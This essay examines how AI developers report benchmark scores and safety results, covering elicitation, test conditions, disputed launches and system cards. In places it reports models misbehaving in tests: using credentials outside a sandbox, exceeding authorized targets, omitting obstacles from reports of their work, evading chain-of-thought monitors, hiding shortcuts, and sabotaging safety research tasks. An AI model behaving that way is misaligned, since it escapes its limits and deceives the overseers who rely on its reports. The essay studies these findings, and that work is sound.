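# Honest claims about AI capability and safety, and what developers disclose

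## What developers claim and what makes a claim honest

AI developers are companies that build large AI models, such as OpenAI, which makes the GPT models behind ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. When they release a model, they tell the public what it can do and how safe it is, mostly in their own words and based mostly on tests that their own staff chose, ran and wrote up. The industry has no agreed rule for how many attempts a model gets at a test question, what a word such as "aligned" means, or which results a developer must publish. Customers, investors and governments still act on these claims. The question is whether an individual developer can speak honestly about its models without shared rules like these.

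### Four kinds of claim

A capability claim is a statement about what a model can do. The most common kind is a score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of grading the answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 post that launched the model of that name, reports that Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks on SRE-Bench in a single attempt. SRE-Bench tests whether a model can work out what a program does without seeing its source code. Developers also describe single feats. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that these models took 30 hours to formalize the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which means putting it into a form a computer can check. A single feat doesn't show how often a model fails at tasks of similar difficulty.

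Some claims compare a model with its rivals. IBTimes UK reported in *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) that OpenAI put its GPT-6.2 Astra 5.5 percentage points above Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work. For such a comparison, both scores must be correct and measured under similar conditions. Astra's score covered 122 tasks, while Fable's covered 113. Other comparisons include no number, such as OpenAI's description of GPT-6 Astra as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model".

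A safety claim is a statement that a model's risk is low, or that named measures keep it low. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic assessed the risk of unsafe behavior by the model in high-stakes situations as low. Test scores support such a claim. Anthropic ran the model through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, and in 3.1% of them the model used credentials or files from outside it, compared with 39% for Mythos 5, an earlier model. Somebody still has to judge whether a rate of 3.1% means the risk is low, because no calculation settles that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a blogger's review of Anthropic's safety document for the model, tentatively agreed that the risk of misaligned behavior was low. He also wrote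 that readers need to know what higher test result would have crossed Anthropic's threshold for biological risk.

The remaining kind of claim is a promise about future conduct. When Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, it wrote that it intended to publish certain research results in the coming months. Nobody can check such a statement against the facts when it appears, and its honesty depends on what the speaker intends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* (2007) recounts the philosopher J. L. Austin's view that a promise is insincere when the speaker does not intend to keep it, much as an assertion is insincere when the speaker lies. A developer that meant to publish and later dropped the plan may have broken its word, but it did not lie.

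Developers make these claims in several documents. A launch post is a web page, written largely for customers, that introduces a model through scores and comparisons. A system card, which some developers call a model card, accompanies the model and reports its tests, risks and safeguards. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities require which safeguards, so it consists largely of conditional promises. Readers often need one document to understand another. For example, OpenAI wrote in its launch post that GPT-6 Astra met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in its safety framework, and a reader needs the framework to know what that entails.

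### Elicitation

A test result depends on the model and on how hard the testers tried to get its best performance, which researchers call elicitation. Testers can write better prompts, allow more attempts, give the model more computing time to reason, connect it to tools such as a web browser, or train it further on the kind of task being tested. They can also improve the scaffold, the software around a model that passes it instructions and carries out its actions.

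How much elicitation is right depends on the purpose of the test. A customer who plans to type a question once has little use for a result that took extensive elicitation. But someone who wants to know whether a model could help an attacker should elicit strongly, because a weak test may miss a dangerous ability. The European Union's code of practice for AI therefore requires signatories to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation, matched both to what potential misusers could do and to the model's expected use, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). Some developers make a similar commitment. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one framework that lists extra training, prompt optimization, tools and setups with several cooperating models. The reviewers gave that passage 75% on their criterion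 for elicitation and wanted more detail, for instance on the computing power used for the extra training.

Readers who see only a score cannot tell how much of it is due to the model and how much to the way it was tested. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), a study of one benchmark for AI assistants, makes this point about published scores in general: if one team tests model A with its best scaffold and another tests model B with theirs, the difference between the scores is partly due to the scaffolds. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, go further and argue that a capability claim without its elicitation settings is really a claim about a testing configuration. In their example, if a test falls short in nine settings and each shortfall preserves 90% of the model's performance, only 39% remains. They acknowledge that treating the settings as independent is a simplification.

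Their evidence shows how easily a report can omit the settings, though it comes from academic papers and so does not measure how developers behave. Among papers on models that can reason at length before answering, 21.2% of the full texts and 2.2% of the abstracts disclosed whether that reasoning was on or off. About half of the abstracts they audited drew conclusions about "AI" as a whole instead of the models tested. OpenAI does disclose some of its settings for GPT-6 Astra. In a note under the tables, it explains that each score is the maximum at any level of reasoning effort and that results may differ slightly from those of the ChatGPT product.

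### One model with several true scores

In an invented example, a developer tests a new model on a benchmark of 100 tasks and obtains five results, all correct.

| Score | How the developer arrived at it | Belief it invites |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | One attempt at each task | A user who asks once gets a right answer six times in ten |
| 66.7% | One attempt, after dropping ten failed tasks as unusable | The model solves two out of three sound tasks |
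| 70% | The most frequent answer over many attempts | A user who pays for repeated runs gets seven right answers in ten |
| 75% | With tools | The model solves three tasks in four when it can search and run code |
| 82% | Any correct answer in ten attempts counts | The model is able to solve four tasks in five |

The 70% and the 82% both come from repeated attempts. The 70% comes from a majority vote, which doesn't require the user to know the right answer, only to take the most common one. The 82% is useful only to someone who can recognize the correct answer among ten, such as a programmer with an automatic test for the code. It doesn't help a patient with ten different diagnoses. A safety tester should be more interested in an attacker who needs only one success and loses nothing by failing nine times, and for that case 82% is the relevant figure.

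A reader also learns more about the model's reliability from the 60% and the 82% together than from either figure alone. If the model had the same 60% chance of solving every task on every attempt, it would fail a given task ten times in a row with probability 0.4^10, or about one in ten thousand, and would solve practically all 100 tasks within ten attempts. In fact, it failed all ten attempts on 18 of them. If the single attempt behind the 60% was the first of the ten, the model missed another 22 tasks on that attempt and solved them on a later one.

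The developer gets 66.7% by dividing the same 60 successes by 90 tasks instead of 100. Dropping the ten tasks may make the score more accurate, because some benchmark tasks have wrong answer keys or missing files, and a failure on such a task reveals nothing about the model. But a developer who checks only the failed tasks for faults will raise the score even if just as many of the passed tasks are faulty. By combining these choices, the developer could truthfully report 91.1% (82 out of 90) instead of 60%, if all ten dropped tasks came from the 18 that the model never solved.

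Developers can report the same test results as different percentages. In a test of finding known software flaws, Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% and the older Claude Opus 5.5 found 81.3%. Help Net Security described the difference as a relative increase of 10.2%. It is also a gain of 8.3 percentage points, or about 44% fewer missed flaws.

### Assertion, implicature, lying and error

An assertion is a speech act that presents something as true and makes the speaker answerable for it. "Our model solved 82 of 100 tasks in at least one of ten attempts" is an assertion. Much of what readers take from a text is implicature, which is what they may fairly infer from a statement beyond what it says. The philosopher Paul Grice based his theory of implicature on general maxims of conversation. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a speaker is asked where John spends the summer and answers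 "Somewhere in Canada". The listener infers that the speaker does not know the exact place.

OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra reports a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorized target. Astra did so in 0% of cases, compared with 48% for its predecessor. A reader might well infer that Astra reliably stays within bounds. Six days later, OpenAI added a caveat to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. The caveat rules out that inference, but the 0% figure is still a correct report of the test.

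According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), the most widely accepted definition of lying is making a statement to another person that one believes to be false, with the intention that this person believe it. The invented developer would lie if it wrote that its model solved 75 tasks without tools while its own records showed 60. Because the definition depends on what the speaker believes, a statement can be a lie even if it happens to be true. Some philosophers don't require an intention to deceive. Andreas Stokke counts it as lying to assert something one believes to be false, even if everyone present knows it is false.

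Misleading means causing a false belief, on purpose or carelessly, while saying only true things. Suppose a rival's model solves 65 of the same 100 tasks in one attempt. If the invented developer prints a chart with 70% for its own model and 65% for the rival's, without mentioning the majority vote, both figures are true but readers will rank the models wrongly. Doing this deliberately is commonly called paltering. Most definitions distinguish it from lying, though a few philosophers hold that a speaker who implies what he believes to be false has lied.

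An honest error is a false statement that the speaker believed. Anthropic corrected its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 two days after publishing it. The document had given the wrong effort level for the model's best result on one benchmark and had labeled several figures Mythos instead of Fable. Anthropic had also corrected its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, removing a quotation that came from a different model. Nothing in these corrections suggests that Anthropic knew of the mistakes beforehand. A falsehood can also be neither a lie nor an honest error. *Lying, deception, and related concepts* discusses what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit, a statement by someone who doesn't care whether it is true. A developer that publishes a number without caring where it came from has not made an honest error if the number is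 wrong.

### Lying needs a common language

In *Lying and Deception in Games* (2019), the economist Joel Sobel distinguishes lying from deception mathematically. He considers a sender who knows the true state of the world and a receiver who does not. Some messages have an accepted meaning, which is a set of possible states. Such a message is true if the set includes the actual state and a lie if it does not. It is the whole truth only if the set contains nothing but the actual state. A message without an accepted meaning is neither true nor a lie.

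Under this definition, whether the sentence "our model scores 82%" is honest depends on what developers and readers understand an unqualified score to mean. If they all take it to mean one attempt per task, the hypothetical developer is lying. If they take it to mean the best result under any setting, the sentence is true but incomplete. If it has no accepted meaning, the developer cannot lie with it. "Most aligned model" has the same problem, since developers have no common measure of alignment.

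Deception, in Sobel's sense, requires no accepted meanings. It requires that the sender have some idea of what the receiver will conclude. A message m is deceptive if the sender could have sent another message n such that

belief after m = p × (belief after n) + (1 − p) × ρ,

where p is less than 1 and ρ is a belief that gives the true state no chance at all. The message m, in other words, leaves the receiver with a diluted version of the better belief. Suppose the developer expects the bare "82%" to leave readers 30% confident that the model scores 60% in one attempt, which is the truth, and 70% confident that it scores 82% in one attempt. The longer message "60% in one attempt, 82% if any of ten counts" would make them certain of the truth. Then p is 0.3, ρ is certainty in the wrong figure, and the bare score is deceptive whether or not it is a lie.

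The figure "82%" would not fool readers who already know that developers quote the best of ten attempts. Sobel likewise notes that when sellers inflate their claims and buyers fully discount them, the claims are lies but not deceptive. People sometimes call this puffery. The US Federal Trade Commission treats a practice as deceptive only if it misleads a consumer who acts reasonably and also has a material effect on that consumer. Sobel treats harm to the receiver's decisions separately and calls it damage.

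### Four views

People who accept these distinctions can still disagree about what a single developer can do. Some think honest claims need shared conventions, which people follow because they expect others to, since without them a score or a safety term has no settled meaning. Others think one developer can be honest alone, by stating exactly what it tested, how it tested it, and what it does not know. A third group thinks claims need outside checks, because readers cannot rely on statements that only the speaker can verify. A fourth thinks the law must set the terms, because developers that profit from exaggeration will not restrain themselves for long. The disagreement depends partly on two factual questions, whether readers believe truthful claims when rivals exaggerate and whether common reporting standards make claims comparable.

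## How developers announce capabilities

OpenAI and Anthropic both disclose some of the conditions behind their scores. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it published 40 rows of test results and 17 footnotes. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for a model released two months later, lists 14 benchmarks above one short paragraph of notes.

| Condition | OpenAI on GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic on Claude Fable 5.2 |
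|---|---|---|
| Attempts per task | Given for one benchmark | Not given |
| Tools | Marked on two benchmarks | Marked on two benchmarks |
| Reasoning effort | Best result at any level | Highest level, with exceptions marked |
| Exclusions | Claude models missing from three life-science tests | Different tasks for each company on one cybersecurity test |
| Who ran rivals' models | Given for some benchmarks | Given for one benchmark |
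| Error margins | None in the tables | None in the table |

Reasoning effort is a setting for how much a model reasons before it answers, and the two companies' rules for it can give the same model different scores. ARC Prize, the foundation behind ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games, tested Astra at six levels of effort. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that, in software suited to OpenAI's models, Astra scored 99.9% at the third-highest level and 98.6% at the highest. OpenAI's table lists the 99.9% score, but under Anthropic's rule it would list 98.6%. The difference is small here, but a developer that always picks the best of several noisy results will, on average, slightly overstate its model's performance.

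The number of attempts can matter more. Astra scored 88.0% on SRE-Bench with a single attempt and 99.2% within four. For the later GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI reported an unusually strict figure on a spreadsheet analysis test. The model answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts, according to IBTimes UK. A reader who took that for an ordinary single-attempt score would underestimate the model.

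Without error margins, readers can't tell which gaps between models are meaningful. Astra scored 39.0% on an internal OpenAI test containing 20 recent vulnerabilities in the Chrome browser's V8 engine. If the 20 are a random sample of such flaws, the standard error could be as large as √(0.39 × 0.61 / 20), or about 11 percentage points. The older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%, a gap that chance is unlikely to explain. OpenAI adds in a footnote that a limit on the number of turns lowered Sol's score, and that Sol reached 11.5% when it ran into fewer limits. Smaller gaps are harder to judge. On DeepSWE, a coding test, OpenAI lists 74.1% for Astra, 73.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and 73.7% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, but the table doesn't show whether a second run would produce the same order.

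### Comparisons with rivals

A developer that compares its model with a rival's has to run the rival's model itself or take a score from someone else, and OpenAI did both. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, it used Claude scores that the benchmark's authors had produced with the official settings, and avoided the modified tasks and grading in Anthropic's system card. On BenchCAD, a test of computer-aided design, it listed Claude scores obtained with three modifications from that system card. On HealthBench Professional, a test of answers to medical questions, it ran the Claude models itself.

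Anthropic's Fable models are hard to compare because their safeguards block many questions about biology and cybersecurity and pass them to an older Claude model, the fallback. OpenAI left Fable 5 and 5.1 out of three life-science tests, saying they refuse most of the questions. On HealthBench Professional, it let Opus 5 answer the questions that Fable 5.1 refused. The leaderboard for Agents' Last Exam dropped the nine tasks on which a fallback had replaced Fable 5.2.

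These choices affect rankings. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the earlier Fable 5 came first on the Intelligence Index, a combined score from the independent tester Artificial Analysis, with the fallback's answers included. Where testers counted refusals as failures, its standing dropped significantly. Including the fallback gives a fair picture of the product, since customers receive those answers, but a poorer picture of what Fable itself can do.

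Some comparisons use scores from different tests. Anthropic lists 76.3% for Mythos 5.2 on CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity benchmark, beside 61% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber. According to a note under the table, each company's scores come from its own set of tasks. The 15-point gap therefore reflects differences in both the models and the tasks, and readers can't tell from the page how much each contributes.

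Google launched Gemini 4 Carbon in October 2026. *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) introduced it as Google's strongest model, with "state-of-the-art cybersecurity and long horizon capabilities". Hindustan Times' *Two weeks, a new AI frontier* (2026) reports that Google put Carbon at 54.8% and OpenAI's Astra at 42.4% on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra's figure matches the score OpenAI had published with the benchmark's six-hour time limit lifted. OpenAI wrote that lifting the limit made little difference because its models work fast. It could make more difference for a slower model, so readers need to know whether Carbon ran under the limit.

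Google also reported that Carbon made about half as many unsupported claims as its predecessor, Gemini 4 Argon, in internal tests. But *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Carbon had a higher hallucination rate (the rate at which a model presents false statements as fact) than Argon on an outside test of factual knowledge. Both results can be correct, because a model may stick closely to documents it is given and still guess when it answers from memory. A customer who reads only "fewer unsupported claims" will probably expect improvement on both kinds of task.

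Chinese developers face the same choices. Moonshot AI, whose Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46 on the Intelligence Index against Carbon's 59, explained its choices unusually clearly for an earlier model, Kimi K2 Thinking, in November 2025. On the text-only questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard academic test, Moonshot reported that the model scored 23.9% without tools, 44.9% with tools, and 51.0% in a "heavy" mode that combines eight parallel attempts. DeepSeek, also Chinese, explained in January 2025 that it had sampled 64 answers per question to estimate the single-attempt score of its model R1. Averaging over many answers reduces the effect of luck without raising the expected score, whereas counting only the best of the 64 would raise it. Both companies also released their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so outsiders could rerun the tests.

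### From 7.8% to 99.9%

The most widely repeated number from the GPT-6 Astra launch depended on the software around the model, called a harness or scaffold. OpenAI's table lists 99.9% for Astra on ARC-AGI-3 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to a footnote, Astra ran in OpenAI's own harness with two settings changed "to better match real-world performance". The footnote doesn't mention that Sol's score came from ARC Prize's standard harness, as the technology news site TNW pointed out in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (2026). TNW admitted that its own launch coverage had repeated the comparison without this caveat.

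In the standard harness, a model can carry notes from one move to the next, but it loses its private reasoning after each action. OpenAI's harness keeps that reasoning and summarizes the history when it grows too long. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness, so the like-for-like improvement over Sol is about 55 percentage points, compared with 92 in OpenAI's table. With its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7% in the harness that kept its history, 34 points above its best result in the standard one.

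Two OpenAI employees had already defended the company's choice of harness in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). They argued that the standard harness made Sol look worse than it is, because Sol had to work out each game anew after every move. With the two settings enabled, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. They recommended that testers use the settings OpenAI uses in its own products, which is reasonable if the goal is to measure what customers will get. The July results also mean that OpenAI knew the size of the effect on Sol about five weeks before it published the table with the 7.8% figure.

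ARC Prize defends the standard harness as a way to compare all models under the same minimal conditions, and accepts that the other harness measures something different. It now reports both results, labeled separately. The order of the leading models depends on which result a reader uses. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 later scored 79% in the standard harness, ahead of Astra, and 97.7% in its developer's harness, slightly behind Astra.

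### Disputes of 2025

Similar disputes broke out several times in 2025. In February, Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grok 3 with a chart of scores on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. The chart showed Grok 3 at about 93% and OpenAI's o3-mini, at high effort, at about 87%. For Grok 3, xAI had taken the most frequent of 64 answers to each question, the method behind the 70% in the previous section's invented example, while o3-mini's score came from single attempts. Kyle Wiggers of TechCrunch reported in *Did xAI lie about Grok 3's benchmarks?* (2025) that Grok 3 scored lower when both models had one attempt. The numbers in the chart were true, but a reader would have concluded that Grok 3 did better under equal conditions. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, replied that OpenAI had published similarly misleading charts, although those compared OpenAI's models with each other.

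In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena, a website where people compare two anonymous chatbot answers and vote for the better one. The score put Maverick in second place, but it came from a version tuned for conversation that Meta had not released. Meta's announcement did call this version an "experimental chat version". Developers who chose Maverick because of its rank therefore got a different model from the one voters had liked. When LMArena tested the downloadable version, that version ranked 32nd. LMArena said Meta should have made the customization clearer, and tightened its rules. Meta replied that it experiments with all kinds of custom variants.

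Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) reported that LMArena let developers test many variants privately and publish only the best score. It found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants in the months before the Llama 4 release. If 27 variants are equally good and each score has a standard error of 10 points, the highest score will on average be about 20 points above the true value. Real variants differ in quality, so some of the gain from choosing among them is genuine.

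Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 models with downloadable weights had together received less than 30%. Developers can use this data to train models toward what voters prefer. LMArena disputed parts of the analysis, arguing that every developer is free to submit more models and that it makes little sense to publish scores for models the public cannot use. The first argument partly addresses fairness among developers, but it doesn't help readers of the leaderboard, who see one score and don't know how many others there were.

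In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved over 25% of the problems on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult math problems on which no other model had passed 2%. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. Epoch AI, the research group that had built FrontierMath with funding from OpenAI, then tested the released model and got about 10%. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used more computing power or a better scaffold, and noted that the two tests used different problem sets, with 180 problems in OpenAI's and 290 in its own. On sets of this size, chance would explain only a few points of the roughly 15-point gap.

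OpenAI had mentioned in December that the 25% came from heavy use of computing power, and its chart included a lower result close to Epoch AI's. ARC Prize, which had tested both versions on an earlier benchmark, said the released o3 was a different model from the one it had seen in December. An OpenAI employee explained that the company had optimized the released version for speed and everyday use. So the original claim was accurate about an internal system, but many people took it as a forecast of what they would soon be able to use, and OpenAI did little at the release to correct them.

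The last case differs from these because its central claim was false. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then an OpenAI vice president, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and had made progress on eleven others. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogs these problems, called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation". His site labeled a problem "open" when he personally did not know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found published papers that contained the solutions. Weil deleted the post. The OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck acknowledged that the model had only searched the literature, but insisted that this was difficult and useful work.

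If Weil took the label on Bloom's site at face value, he made an honest error about a convention, because Bloom used "open" in a different sense from the one nearly everyone who read the post would understand. OpenAI's models have since produced original results on a large scale, including solutions to or progress on 372 mathematics problems that the company posted in October 2026, according to Retraction Watch. The 2025 episode therefore doesn't show what current models can do in mathematics.

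### From a score to a claim

Readers drew wrong conclusions about Grok 3, Maverick and o3 from correct numbers because people used each score to support a claim that the test did not cover. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) offers a framework for spotting such gaps, drawn from psychometrics, the study of how to measure abilities and traits in people. It treats validity as a property of the claim based on a test, so the same score can be good evidence for one claim and poor evidence for another. For example, a high score on a mathematics benchmark may support the claim that a model can solve exam problems, but the claim that it can reason in general needs more evidence.

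The framework separates claims about a criterion from claims about a construct. A criterion is something testers can measure directly, such as the share of software bugs a model fixes. A construct is an abstract property, such as intelligence, that testers can only infer from other measurements. Claims about a construct need a theory of what the property consists of and evidence that the test measures it.

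Salaudeen and colleagues distinguish five kinds of validity. Content validity is whether the tasks cover everything the claim is about. Criterion validity is whether scores agree with an accepted standard of success, such as an expert's judgment of finished work. Construct validity is whether the test captures the abstract property it is meant to measure. External validity is whether the result holds in other settings, and it failed when readers applied o3's December score to the model released in April. Consequential validity covers what happens when people act on the scores. LMArena's problem is partly of this kind, because developers who care about their rank have a reason to tune models to voters' tastes.

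OpenAI's launch post called GPT-6 Astra the world's most intelligent model, a claim about an abstract quality that tests measure only indirectly. The same post included the Intelligence Index, on which Astra scored 61.2, below Claude Opus 5 at 63.1 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 65.7. Astra led on many other tests, so OpenAI can defend its description by giving those more weight. But it did not explain what it meant by intelligence or why the index should count for less. The index scores are also of limited use because they can't be compared across versions. Astra scored 57 on a newer version a few weeks later, and readers can't infer anything about the model from that drop because the tests had changed.

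A test by Epoch AI shows how much criterion validity can matter. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks, but on the work tasks Astra averaged 65% and Fable 82%. None of the six models met the full standard on any task, although two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analyzing a data center.

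Epoch AI's observations suggest why benchmarks missed this. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. A benchmark with an answer key rarely tests whether a model can choose the right finding to emphasize, because that choice is already built into the question. A buyer who relied on the index would have expected the two models to be about equally useful for this kind of research.

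OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) carries the heading "A new standard for professional work". Epoch AI's results are evidence against a broad reading of that heading, though they come from one organization with particular tasks and standards. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra passed assignments on a legal benchmark at more than twice the rate of Fable 5.2, while Fable 5.2 seems to do better on Epoch AI's research. Both are professional work, and a claim about one kind would be easier to support than a claim about all of it.

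### Short posts and long system cards

A common defense of launch posts is that they have to be short and that readers can find the details in the system card. Anthropic's product page refers readers to the system card for its methods, and the card does contain less flattering results than the page. Mowshowitz listed tests that Anthropic had left out of its main chart. On ProgramBench, a programming test, Fable 5.2 scored 85.6%, below both Fable 5.1 (87.6%) and the cheaper Opus 5.5 (91.2%). On PhysicianBench, it fell from 68% to 64%, which Anthropic attributed to noise. Anthropic hadn't hidden these results, and its main chart also includes some losses, such as Gemini 4 Carbon's lead on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows.

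The defense works less well for OpenAI. Its system card for GPT-6 Astra deals mostly with safety topics such as robustness, alignment and how easily people can monitor the model's reasoning. For many of the coding and mathematics scores, the natural place for the test conditions is the footnotes of the launch post. OpenAI does put them there, and a patient reader can learn a good deal from the footnotes, including facts that weaken OpenAI's own comparisons.

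Few readers are that patient, and people who repeat the scores tend to leave out the test conditions. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* (2026) listed many of Anthropic's numbers without saying which effort levels or safeguards applied. It also credited Mythos 5.2 with 74.6% on a test of scientific research, which was Fable's score. Mythos scored 75.3%, and Anthropic had printed both figures in the same table cell. Anthropic isn't responsible for a newspaper's mistake, but every developer can foresee that most people will see its scores secondhand.

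Including a test condition in the model's name is one way to keep it attached to the score. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* reports an Intelligence Index score of 65 for "Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback)", so anyone who copies the full name also copies the effort level and how refusals were handled. The same model scored 62 at the lower "high" setting.

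## What developers publish about safety

Developers put most of their safety evidence in system cards. The practice grew out of a 2019 paper, *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, in which Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues argued that every trained model should come with a document of one or two pages. It would state what the model was for, how well it worked for different groups of people, and which uses its makers advised against. One of their examples broke down the error rates of a program that detects smiles in photographs by age and gender.

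In March 2023 OpenAI published a system card of about 60 pages for GPT-4. It described how outside experts had tried to get dangerous help from the model and what OpenAI had changed in response. In the accompanying technical report, OpenAI withheld the model's size, its training data and the computing power used to train it, citing competition and safety. Many developers still report tests without disclosing what went into the model.

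In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments to the White House. One commitment, quoted in Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI*, was to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases". The companies did not define a significant release or say how soon the report must follow. In May 2024, 16 companies, this time including xAI, agreed at a summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks and to be open about how they apply them. They made an exception for information that would increase risks or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. Neither set of commitments carried a penalty, but California and the European Union have since made some of this reporting compulsory.

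Anthropic now also publishes risk reports, including one in August 2026, that assess risk across its models. The card for Mythos 5.2 presents its alignment risk assessment as an update to an earlier one, according to Mowshowitz, so readers need both documents to follow the argument.

### Late and missing cards

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its safety results weeks later. Google called the first release experimental and said the model card would follow when the model became generally available. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model (one at the leading edge of what AI can do). xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 and published a model card about six weeks later, after safety researchers at rival companies had criticized it for not publishing one.

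Google and OpenAI could argue that they had kept the White House commitments. Transformer noted that some people read the commitments as allowing a report to come after the release, and OpenAI could deny that GPT-4.1 was "significant". xAI had never joined the commitments. But for several weeks nobody outside Google could tell whether it had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro for dangerous abilities. When a company that usually publishes a card launches a model without one, readers may also assume that it ran the tests and found nothing serious.

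OpenAI now documents smaller releases too. It published the GPT-6 Astra system card on September 3, 2026, the day it launched the model. In October it published *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) for GPT-6.1 Terra, a model released between two flagship versions. The addendum covers many of the same topics as the Astra card, including deception of users and jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page also lists cards and addenda for other models, including an image generator and a cybersecurity model. Google published a safety document for Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026. xAI released cards alongside Grok 4 Fast and Grok 4.1 in the autumn of 2025.

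### What the cards cover

Anthropic's system cards are very long. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, put the card for those two models at 319 pages, and the September card for their successors was more than 200. Anthropic launched Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, 2026, and Mowshowitz published his review of their card two days later. That card covers biological and cybersecurity risks, the model's ability to speed up AI research, influence campaigns, honesty, cheating during training, and the model's welfare.

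The first 70 pages of OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra cover the model's behavior, and later pages cover the dangerous capabilities in OpenAI's safety framework.

| Topic in the GPT-6 Astra card | Approximate length |
|---|---|
| How well people can monitor the model's reasoning | 28 pages |
| Alignment | 23 pages |
| Responses to harmful requests | 6 pages |
| Resistance to jailbreaks and similar attacks | 4 pages |
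| Health | 2 pages |
| False statements of fact | 1 page |
| Training data and methods | 1 page |
| Use of the model inside OpenAI | Less than 1 page |

Two of the alignment pages cover tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and less than one covers tests by Apollo Research, a company that specializes in detecting deceptive behavior in models. xAI's 2025 cards were only a few pages long. xAI grouped the results under potential for abuse, worrying tendencies and dangerous knowledge, and explained little about how it weighed them.

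The longer cards contain results that make the developer look bad. OpenAI acknowledges several in the overview of its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Both new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. Both also resisted jailbreaks less well at first, and OpenAI adjusted which requests they refuse. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

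Google's October document describes a training run in which the company accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to the model's written reasoning. The penalty taught the model to mention shortcuts less. The model discussed them 61% less often, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google reported both figures, though readers who saw only the first would have thought the model had improved a lot.

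Researchers at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, compared Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. They did not test the models themselves. Their *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that outsiders can't reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest results, because they depend on internal test software, large computing budgets or settings that customers can't use. The researchers saw similar practices at OpenAI and Google. They rated Anthropic above both for what it discloses about comparisons with rivals and about contamination, where test questions end up in a model's training data.

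Simula's main criticism is that Anthropic reported worse safety results "quietly beneath a reassuring headline". The UK institute had found that Mythos 5 was about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research tasks, meaning to work against attempts to test it. The model and its safeguards had also become worse at blocking prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. If Simula's description is fair, readers who stop at the summary will form a false belief even though every sentence in the card is true. But a very low rate can still be low after a sevenfold increase, so judging how reassuring the headline should have been requires the absolute figures.

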